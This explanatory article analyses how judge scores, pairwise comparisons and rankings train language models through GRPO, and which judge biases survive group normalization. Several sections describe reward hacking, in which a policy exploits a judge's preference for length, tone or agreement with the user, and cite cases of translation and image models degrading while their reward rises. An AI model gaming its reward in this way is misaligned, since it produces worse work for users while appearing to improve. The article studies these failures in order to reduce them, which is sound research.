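# Whether relative judgments make AI-feedback training more robust to evaluator bias

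## How do scores, comparisons and rankings from a judge train a model?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a language model using another model's evaluations. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A second model, called the judge, evaluates them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like those the judge rated highly more likely. AI feedback means any training signal that comes from a judge instead of from people or an automatic check.

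Judges are known to sometimes favour long answers, confident answers or whichever answer comes first in the prompt, regardless of quality. Training on such verdicts can push the policy in the same direction. Many recent methods use only how the judge rates an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. This is appealing partly because some of the judge's errors might cancel out.

### Where judges come in

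A short program can grade some tasks. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual cases as code, which can be checked with unit tests, and mathematics problems with known solutions. These checks give a clear pass or fail, but they need a right answer to check against, which a short story or a long research report doesn't have. Human raters can assess such work, but they are expensive. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI feedback as the scalable alternative.

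A judge can be a prompted judge or a reward model, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) compares the two. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, one or more answers and the grading criteria as text, so a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. A reward model has learned to grade from examples, so its criteria come from its training data. It usually returns a number with no explanation.

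Prompted judges often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the given question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common set-up in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that misses only the criterion of weight 2 earns 4/6, or about 0.67.

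### One prompt in three formats

Suppose the prompt is "Explain why the sky is blue in words a ten-year-old can follow," and the policy has written eight answers, A to H.

In absolute scoring, which papers call "pointwise", the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints a prompt of this kind, which contains the question, the rubric, a single answer and a request for a score from 0 to 10. Scoring eight answers takes 8 calls to the judge if each call covers the whole rubric. If the judge graded each criterion in a separate call, the five to seven items in the paper's rubrics would raise that to 40 to 56 calls.

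In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons (8 × 7 / 2). An answer's reward is usually its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, and 16 answers need 120. Running a tournament or comparing each answer with one stored reference answer takes fewer comparisons.

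In batch ranking ("listwise" or "groupwise" in the literature), the judge sees three or more answers at once and orders them or picks winners. One call can rank all eight. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), several judges each rank the complete group, with ties allowed. The ranking must then be converted into numbers. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) ranks only answers that have passed an automatic check. It gives each answer one point for every answer below it and half a point for every tie, then divides the total by the number of rivals. If A alone ranks first of eight, it gets 7/7. If A and E tie for first, each gets 6.5/7, about 0.93. Without ties, these scores equal the win rates that 28 pairwise comparisons would produce if they agreed with the ranking.

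The compute a judge uses depends on how much it reads as well as how many calls it makes. For a group of 8 answers, the judge reads 8 answers when it scores them, 56 when it compares every pair, and 8 when it ranks them, although a ranking must fit all 8 in one long prompt.

Scores also record more than rankings. Sorting scores produces a ranking, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) derives preference orders from ratings this way. A ranking can't be converted back into the original scores, because it shows that A finished ahead of E but not by how much.

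### One training step

A verdict changes nothing until an algorithm turns it into an update of the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a widely used algorithm for this purpose, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A step begins with sampling: the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, eight in the example here and 64 in the original work. The judge, or some other source of reward, then assigns each answer a number $r_i$. From these numbers GRPO computes an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly the update will reinforce or discourage it:

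$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the group size and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are identical.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how this subtraction developed. The early algorithm REINFORCE weights every sampled answer by its full reward. This gives a very noisy signal, because if all rewards are positive, the algorithm makes even poor answers more likely, though by less than good ones. Later methods subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy would typically get from the same starting point. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard before GRPO, estimates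 this baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

The table shows the example with invented numbers. The scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. For the comparisons, suppose the judge's choices are all consistent with the order A, E, B, D, G, H, C, F.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
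|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.50 | 7/7 | +1.53 |
| E | 9 | +1.50 | 6/7 | +1.09 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 5/7 | +0.65 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 4/7 | +0.22 |
| G | 6 | 0 | 3/7 | −0.22 |
| H | 5 | −0.50 | 2/7 | −0.65 |
| C | 4 | −1.00 | 1/7 | −1.09 |
| F | 3 | −1.50 | 0/7 | −1.53 |

Scores and comparisons put answers with different scores in the same order, but they would train the policy somewhat differently. B, D and G all have the average score, so training on scores would not make any of them more or less likely. With comparisons, the judge must pick a winner in each pair, so training would make B more likely and G less likely. Depending on the judge, these choices may add useful information or be arbitrary choices between equal answers.

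The last part of the step is the update. GRPO changes the policy's parameters so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving refinements aside, the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $o_i$ to prompt $q$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points towards parameters that would raise it. Two restraints keep the move small. GRPO cuts off the incentive to shift a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value at the time of sampling, and a penalty holds the policy close to a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself.

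*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) works out the consequences of giving each answer a single reward at its end. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a friendly opening line gets as much credit as the sentence that explains how air scatters light. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the policy can learn only from contrasts between answers. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however good or bad the answers were.

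GRPO was first used for mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 school- and competition-style questions, with a reward model that had learned from labels based on correct final answers. But the formula does not depend on the subject or the source of the rewards, and researchers have since applied it to tasks that only a judge can grade. The survey of reward models lists translation and story writing among them. Zhang and colleagues train on open-ended medical and scientific questions, and Yang and colleagues on long answers that draw on web research.

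### Two meanings of "relative"

The word "relative" covers two separate operations here, and it is easy to run them together.

Answers can be compared through arithmetic on their separate scores or by the judge itself. In GRPO, the judge grades each answer alone, and the algorithm then subtracts the group's average score. This doesn't change the judging, because the judge still sees only one answer at a time. When the judge compares answers itself, in pairs or in a batch, its verdict on answer A also depends on answer B, and it may respond to different features than when it reads A alone.

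A training method can have the judge compare answers, normalize rewards within a group of answers, or do both. Zhang and colleagues use only group normalization. Their judge scores eight answers one at a time against a rubric, and the scores go into GRPO. Yang and colleagues use both, since their judge compares the answers and GRPO then normalizes the resulting rewards within the group. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it uses comparison without any group average. The basic form of PPO with a reward model uses neither comparison by the judge nor group normalization.

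Reward models are a confusing case, because most of them learn from comparisons and then hand out scores one at a time. A standard training objective minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $R$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Adding five points to both would leave the objective unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Shao and colleagues remark that GRPO's group average suits such models well for this reason. In use, though, a reward model of this kind does absolute scoring, since it grades each answer without sight of the rest.

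This difference matters for bias because arithmetic on scores can only cancel, keep or rescale the errors they already contain, while asking the judge to compare responses can change the errors it makes, for better or worse.

### Four kinds of judge error

It helps to write the judge's score for answer $i$ as a sum:

$$s_i = q_i + c + f_i + p_i + e_i$$

The term $q_i$ is the answer's true quality, and the other terms are errors. This is a simplification, since real errors may not be additive and there is no agreed unit for the quality of a story, but it separates four things that behave differently in training.

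The shared offset $c$ adds the same amount to every answer's score in a group, as when a lenient teacher gives the whole class ten extra marks. It has no index $i$ because it does not vary between answers, so subtracting the group average removes it. Zhang and colleagues test something close to general leniency by giving a judge the same answer under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions and counting how often the verdict stays the same. A permissive instruction might flip only the borderline verdicts, though, and then its effect would not be a pure offset because it would differ between answers.

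Feature bias, $f_i$, depends on a property of the answer that should not count, or should not count so much. A teacher who gives higher marks for neat handwriting has this bias. For language models, the property is usually length, a confident tone or tidy formatting. Answers in the same group differ in these properties, so the error also differs from answer to answer.

Position bias, $p_i$, depends on where an answer appears in the judge's prompt. *GOPO* (2026) describes this risk for pairs, where the judge may prefer the response it reads first. In absolute scoring, position bias cannot favour one answer over another, because each prompt contains only one answer. A comparison prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an instruction to avoid both position bias and length bias, but this does not guarantee that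 the judge will avoid them.

Random noise, $e_i$, is the part of a judgment that would change on another try, as when a teacher gives the same essay a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models it as an independent error for each answer, with a mean of zero. In comparisons, noise can produce contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues treat such cycles mainly as a sign of random error, and contrast them with consistent faults like a steady preference for longer answers. Averaging repeated calls to the judge reduces the noise but does not correct a steady preference.

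Feature bias is particularly dangerous because the policy controls the features. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving its answers. The survey of reward models gives padded answers and agreement with the user's stated opinion as examples. This can happen without the policy intending it. Suppose the judge adds half a point for length. The longer answers in each group then get slightly higher advantages than they deserve, the update makes their wording and length more likely, and the answers in the next group are a little longer. A bias that hardly matters when the judge grades a fixed set of answers can become important over thousands of such steps, because each one pushes the policy in the same direction. Random noise favours different answers each time, so it mostly slows learning without steering the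 policy in a consistent direction.

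## Which judge biases disappear when the group average is subtracted?

Subtracting the group average removes a shared offset completely. A feature bias loses only its average, and the differences between answers stay. To see this, write the judge's score for answer $i$ as

$$s_i = a\,(q_i + \lambda f_i) + b$$

As before, $q_i$ is the answer's quality and $b$ is the shared offset. The feature bias now depends on $f_i$, which measures a feature such as length, and $\lambda$, the number of quality points the judge awards per unit of that feature. The positive number $a$ is the judge's scale, which is large for a judge that spreads its scores widely and small for one that puts almost all its scores between 6 and 8. The formula leaves out position bias and random noise.

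With bars for group means, the average score is $a(\bar q + \lambda \bar f) + b$. Subtracting it gives

$$s_i - \bar s = a\,\big[(q_i - \bar q) + \lambda (f_i - \bar f)\big]$$

and $b$ is gone. The standard deviation of the scores is $a$ times the standard deviation of $q + \lambda f$, so dividing by it removes $a$ as well:

$$A_i = \frac{(q_i - \bar q) + \lambda (f_i - \bar f)}{\text{std}(q + \lambda f)}$$

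Neither step changes $\lambda$, the rate at which the judge trades length against quality. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Correct Is Not Enough* that $b$ cancels for any reward that is the sum of a constant for the problem and a part that varies between answers.

Normalization cancels $a$ only if the judge's score is the whole reward. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes normalized updates as invariant to the magnitude of the reward, which is true under that condition. Suppose a developer adds one point for correct formatting. That point matters little if the judge's scores range over eight points, but a lot if they range over two. Normalizing the total doesn't remove this difference. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses a method that normalizes each reward separately before adding them. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *ViRA* (2026), subtracts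 the mean without dividing, so $a$ still affects the size of the updates, though not which answers they favour.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the judge adds half a point for every hundred words ($\lambda = 0.5$, $a = 1$, $b = 0$).

| Answer | Quality | Length (hundreds of words) | Advantage without length bias | Score with length bias | Advantage with length bias |
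|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | +1.34 | 7.5 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | +0.45 | 7.0 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | −0.45 | 6.5 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −1.34 | 8.0 | +1.34 |

The worst answer now gets the strongest reinforcement, and training discourages the second-best. Subtraction removes only the average length bonus of 1.75 points. The remaining bias lowers the scores of answers 1, 2 and 3 by between 0.25 and 1.25 points each, because they are shorter than average, and raises the score of answer 4 by 2.25.

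If the judge is also lenient and adds 2 to every score, the scores become 9.5, 9, 8.5 and 10. The mean rises by 2 too, so all four advantages stay the same.

A worse answer scores higher than a better one when the difference in their length bonuses exceeds the difference in their quality. Answer 4 is three points worse than answer 1 and 700 words longer, so it scores higher if the judge adds more than 3/7 of a point (about 0.43) per hundred words. If all four answers had been 300 words long, the same biased judge would have produced the correct advantages. The harm depends on both the judge and how much length varies within the group.

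*BiasGRPO* (2026), which uses GRPO to reduce social stereotypes in model outputs, concludes that group normalization extracts a valid training direction if the reward model is "reasonable". The judge has to be reasonable within the groups that the policy actually produces. The judge in the example orders answers 1, 2 and 3 correctly and would do very well on a test set of answers of similar length. But it gets every pair involving answer 4 wrong, and its scores correlate with quality at −0.2 within the group. When the *BiasGRPO* experiments replaced the reward model with another stereotype scorer and kept the same normalization, results were worse on most benchmarks.

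### What training maximizes on average

The length bias does not average out over many groups, so it isn't just the result of one unlucky group. This follows from a standard result about baselines.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy writes it. Suppose the algorithm subtracts from every score a number $B$ that does not depend on the answer. On average, this changes the update by an amount proportional to

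$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[B\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = B \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = B\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Mishra et al. and Shen et al. both derive this result for individual tokens. A baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

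The same proof applies to the judge's offset $b$, which is also a constant, so leniency would not misdirect training even without a baseline. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between two answers that score 7 and 5. Plain REINFORCE, with a learning rate of 1, moves the log-odds of the better answer by +3.5 when it samples that answer and by −2.5 when it samples the other, an average of +0.5. If the judge adds 100 points to both scores, the moves become +53.5 and −52.5. The average is still +0.5, but estimating it would take far more samples.

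GRPO departs slightly from the proof, because the group mean contains the answer's own score. Separating out that score gives

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean of the other answers' rewards. *Le Critique* (2026) states this relation, and *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that the average gradient shrinks by the same factor. With eight answers, the update is 7/8 of its full size and points the same way. A related algorithm called RLOO uses the leave-one-out mean $\bar r_{-i}$ directly, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as keeping the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. After division by the standard deviation even the factor disappears: *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardized leave-one-out advantages are identical to GRPO's. The division itself is less innocent.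 Its divisor depends on every answer in the group, which biases the estimate, as *ViRA* notes, and it can magnify whatever judge bias is left.

Setting aside the division, and the clipping and penalty that limit each update, centred training on average follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,q + \lambda f\,]$$

up to a positive factor. This is what training on the raw scores would maximize too. The result applies to any method that subtracts a baseline depending only on the prompt, including a well-trained value network in PPO, so GRPO has no special protection here. The word "unbiased" can mislead in this literature. It means that the estimated gradient is right on average for the scores the judge gave. If those scores reward length, an unbiased estimate leads the policy accurately towards longer answers.

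Another way to see the cancellation is to write the update in terms of pairs. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the leave-one-out baseline and arrives at an expression equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{2G(G-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} (s_i - s_k)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)\big)$$

Subtracting the group average leaves only differences between answers' scores. The offset cancels in every difference, but the length term $\lambda(f_i - f_k)$ remains. In this sense GRPO already compares answers in pairs, though only by subtracting their scores.

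The group mean is an unbiased baseline only when averaged over all groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, where a group of all passes or all failures produces no update. Among the groups that do produce an update, the mean is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. For a prompt that the policy solves one time in ten, with groups of eight, the group mean averages 0.10 over all groups but about 0.18 over those with both passes and failures. Excluding the other groups doesn't change the average direction of the update for any single prompt, because they would have contributed nothing. It does change how much hard and easy prompts count relative to each other, which is separate from the judge's length bias.

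### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The idea that offsets for a whole prompt carry no useful information is older than GRPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + \delta(x)$$

They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences between answers and have the same optimal policy. The second result follows from the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ that holds it close to a reference model:

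$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $\delta(x)$ to the reward multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

A length bonus depends on the answer $y$, so subtracting the group average does not remove it. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the 700 extra words of answer 4 multiply its odds against answer 1 by $e^{3.5}$, about 33. The three extra quality points of answer 1 divide those odds by only $e^3$, about 20. The odds of the worse answer against the better one are therefore about 1.65 times as high under the optimal policy as under the reference model.

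*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard than having the same optimum. It calls an algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards produce identical updates from the same batch of answers. DPO is invariant, and so is the paper's own algorithm, P3O, which uses the difference between the scores of two answers. PPO is not, because its value network has to learn the offset $\delta(x)$, and until it does, part of the offset remains in the advantages. By the baseline argument, this mostly adds noise. GRPO is invariant because subtracting the group mean removes the whole offset immediately.

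In a test on question answering, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time. Both algorithms trained on the same reward model and could exploit any preference for length in it, so the result is weak evidence about feature bias. P3O also updates whole answers, while PPO works token by token, so the gain may not come from invariance alone.

### Which real biases are constant within a group?

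General leniency is the clearest case of a shared offset, and the offset can differ between prompts. If a judge marks chemistry explanations harshly and poems generously, the difference does no harm, because the algorithm compares each poem only with other poems written for the same prompt.

A judge's preference for its own model family, often called self-preference, is also roughly constant within a GRPO group, because the same policy writes every answer. If the policy and the judge belong to the same family, this preference raises all eight scores, and subtracting the group average removes it. On a leaderboard with models from several companies, the same bias would favour some entrants over others.

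Subtracting the group average only roughly cancels a judge's preference for its own model family, because the judge has to recognize that family from the text. If it favors familiar phrases or a familiar structure, answers with more of these features get a larger bonus. This part of self-preference is a feature bias, and training would reward the policy for writing more like the judge. The bonus also wouldn't cancel in a group that mixes answers from different models.

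Subtracting the group average removes a judge's leniency, but it also removes real differences in quality between groups. Four answers of quality 7, 6, 5 and 4 receive the same advantages as four of quality 3, 2, 1 and 0. This is harmless when the policy only has to learn which answer to a given prompt is better, but it matters when developers compare answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by selecting training data. They scored answers to many prompts, subtracted from each score the average score of separately written reference answers to the same prompt, and kept the top 30%. The order of answers within each prompt did not change, but the human-rated helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Prompts with good answers had lost places to prompts with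 poor ones, so the average score for a prompt evidently reflected real quality as well as the judge's offset.

Subtracting the group average doesn't remove the judge's preferences for length, tone and formatting, because these differ between answers in a group. As training makes the favoured style more common, the answers may become more alike, so the bias affects their relative scores less, but by then the policy has already adopted the style.

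A translation experiment gives an extreme example of a judge error that remains after the group average is subtracted. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained a judge on Chinese–English data to score translations one at a time, and used it in group-relative training of a translation policy for ten languages. The policy learned to answer in English even when the prompt asked for another language. A separate judge's average score fell from 65.71 to 8.15 for translations from English into seven European languages, and from 76.80 to 45.54 for English into Chinese. It rose from 85.50 to 89.01 for Chinese into English, where English is the right output. The trained judge probably scored English answers too highly whenever they appeared in a group, and subtracting the group average could not remove an error that affected only some of the answers.

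### Where a shared offset survives

Even a uniform offset cancels only if it doesn't push any score past the end of the scale. Suppose three answers deserve 7, 8 and 9 on a 10-point scale, and the judge scores them three points too high. All three get 10, so every advantage is zero. If the judge scores them two points too high, they get 9, 10 and 10. The advantages then change from −1.22, 0 and +1.22 to −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, so the middle answer gets as much credit as the best one.

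Rubrics have the same problem on a smaller scale, since each true-or-false criterion has its own ceiling. In the earlier rubric with weights 3, 2 and 1, a lenient judge may accept the criterion of weight 2 for an answer that fails only that one, which raises its score from 4/6 to 6/6. An answer that met every criterion already scores 6/6 and can't gain anything, so the difference between the two answers is lost before the algorithm receives the scores.

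Judge scores do hit the ceiling in practice. Han and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then used to produce code. Half of the reward came from tests of the final code, and half was a judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's success rate. When the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, it gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. Average accuracy on four coding benchmarks was 51.5% with this judge, 52.3% with test results alone, and 54.9% when a reward model trained for the task was the judge. Han and colleagues attribute the poor result largely to the saturated scores, but the comparison can't isolate that cause because the two judges may also have differed in accuracy and noise.

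Stronger judges also give the top score often. In the translation study, Yang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the top score to between 28% and 64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it judged them one at a time. One Chinese sentence meant that all meals cost 75% of their usual price. A translation offering "75% off" and a correct one offering "25% off" both received 10 out of 10. The judge may have missed the mistake rather than detected it and given full marks anyway. Either way, the scores are equal, so no calculation on them can show which translation is better.

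An offset can also persist when the judge compares each answer with an anchor response, a stored or reference answer from another model. Suppose the judge adds three points to answers from the policy's family, but not to the anchor, which has a quality of 6. Without the bonus, answers of quality 7, 6, 5 and 4 would win, tie, lose and lose against the anchor. With it, the judge scores them 10, 9, 8 and 7, so all four win and get the same reward, which makes their advantages zero.

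Using probabilities instead of plain wins reduces the problem. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) rewards each answer with the probability that it beats a reference answer. If that probability is $\sigma$ of the score difference, the four answers should receive 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, but the family bonus raises these to 0.98, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73. After GRPO's normalization, the advantage of the best answer drops from +1.41 to +0.98 and that of the second-best rises from +0.41 to +0.68. The order stays the same, but the gap between these two answers shrinks by more than two thirds.

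The cause is again a ceiling, since a probability can't exceed 1. If the reward were the plain difference between the answer's score and the anchor's, the bonus would be the same for all four answers, and subtracting the group average would remove it. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* presents the flattening near 1 as protection against reward hacking, because the policy gains little by raising the score of an answer that already wins. But when the wins come from a family bonus, the flattening weakens the signal before the answers improve. An anchor written by an earlier version of the policy would avoid most of this, because it would receive roughly the same bonus.

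## Does dividing by the group's spread magnify the bias that is left?

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a judge's bias in groups whose answers are almost equally good. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers, and the judge's slight preference for length gives them scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, from shortest to longest. The standard deviation is about 0.011, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four answers scored 4, 5, 6 and 7 on quality alone would get the same advantages, so the update reinforces the longest answer as strongly as if it were three points better than the shortest.

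### How much of an advantage reflects quality

In most groups the answers differ in both quality and length. Suppose the two vary independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_f$. The covariance of the score $q + \lambda f$ with quality is then $\sigma_q^2$, and the standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}$. The correlation between an answer's advantage and its quality is

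$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}} = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}}$$

If a judge's length bias alone would give the scores a standard deviation of half a point ($\lambda\sigma_f = 0.5$) and quality has a standard deviation of 1, the advantages correlate with quality at 0.89. With the same bias but answers closer in quality ($\sigma_q = 0.2$), that correlation falls to 0.37, and the advantages correlate with length at 0.93.

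The division does not cause this fall, because dividing all the numbers in a group by the same positive amount leaves their correlations unchanged. Centred scores would also correlate with quality at only 0.37. The division changes how much each group counts. A group whose scores barely differ would otherwise produce a small update, but the division gives the advantages in every group a standard deviation of 1, even where almost all the variation comes from bias.

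The table splits the advantage into a part due to quality and a part due to length, and gives the standard deviation of each. With division, the standard deviation of the quality part equals the correlation just derived.

| Quality spread $\sigma_q$ | Bias spread $\lambda\sigma_f$ | Quality part, with division | Length part, with division | Length part, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
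| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 5 |

Suppose a batch contains one group like the first row and one like the second. Without division, the quality parts add up to 1.2 and the length parts to 1.0. With division, they add up to 1.27 and 1.38, so length now outweighs quality. The real imbalance may be larger, because making answers longer takes much the same change for every prompt, while making them better takes different changes for different prompts.

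The last row shows the opposite effect. When the bias is very large, division shrinks it from 5 to about 1.

Random noise behaves in a similar way. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* derives the chance that GRPO gives the correct sign to an answer one standard deviation from the group mean, assuming independent, normally distributed judge errors. For a group of eight and noise of half a point, that chance is about 98% when $\sigma_q = 1$ and 67% when $\sigma_q = 0.2$. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum possible noise in a prompt's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. Unlike a preference for length, however, noise averages out over many groups.

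Pass-or-fail rewards limit the amplification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that for groups of eight with at least one pass and one fail, dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51, because the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Scores on a continuous scale have no such minimum standard deviation. In the same paper, a model learns to recommend items, and the reward is the share of up to 40 people who named the item. If only one list in a group contains a named item, that list gets the same advantage whether one person or all 40 named the item. One run with these rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on list length, trained normally, and dividing by each group's standard deviation helped, so the divergence is a worst case.

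The effect of dividing depends on how unequal the groups' spreads are. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) measured this in simulated control tasks. In two of them, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations stayed within about three times the 5th, and dividing by the standard deviations changed the final scores very little. The paper reports no comparable measurement for language-model judges. A judge that gives nearly identical scores within some groups and very different scores within others would produce a much wider range of standard deviations.

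### When the bias stops pushing

Once every answer in a group has a confident tone, the judge's bonus for confidence is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantages. By then the policy has already learned the tone. The bonus no longer pushes the policy further toward it, but only a real loss of quality, or the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, would push it back.

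By then the policy has learned the feature. The reward no longer pushes the policy further toward it, but the offset doesn't push the policy back either. Only a real loss of quality, or the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model, would do that.

Division also keeps the push at full strength in groups of equal quality until the last differences in length are gone, whereas without division the push weakens gradually as the answers become more alike. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) demonstrates this for agents that earn an added reward for predicting what they will observe next. When the added reward accounts for nearly all the spread within a group, its coefficient cancels out of the advantage. Its contribution vanishes only when it is nearly the same for the whole group. Changing the coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and performance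 collapsed in every run.

Reducing a judge's length bias tenfold would therefore not help in groups where the answers are otherwise equal, because scores of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 yield the same advantages as 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It would still help in groups with real differences in quality, where it raises the correlation between advantage and quality. The constant that implementations add to the denominator offers little protection. In the *Dark Room* experiments it was $10^{-6}$, about ten thousand times smaller than the standard deviation of the smaller set of scores.

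### "Illusory advantage" in image generation

The best-known argument that this amplification causes reward hacking comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. In the baseline runs, a reward model scored each image separately, and the scores kept rising while the images got worse. The images gradually became unnaturally dark when the reward model was UnifiedReward, and heavily oversaturated from about step 160 when it was HPSv2.

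Wang and colleagues attribute this to an "illusory advantage". Images for the same prompt look alike, so their scores cluster tightly, and dividing by the small standard deviation $\sigma_r$ turns trivial gaps into large advantages. They show that the gradient for a group contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$. Training then optimizes the policy for tiny score differences that reflect flaws in the reward model. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and images from the policy trained with HPSv2 collapsed earlier, which fits the explanation. But this evidence comes from only two reward models, which also differ in the flaws they reward.

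To remedy this, they have a judge compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. On UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts introduced in the same work, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether each image meets the listed requirements. The model trained on win rates scored 69.46, against 63.62 for the best score-based run and 61.30 for the untrained model. The largest gains over the score-based run were in rendering text (47.13 against 34.44) and in prompts that need logical reasoning (44.09 against 32.05). Win-rate training also scored higher on two established benchmarks, by 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

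This comparison changes both the judge model and the type of judgment, from scores to pairwise preferences. An ablation therefore kept the UnifiedReward scores and turned them into win rates, with an image winning each pair in which it had the higher score.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
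| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Direct pairwise comparison | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

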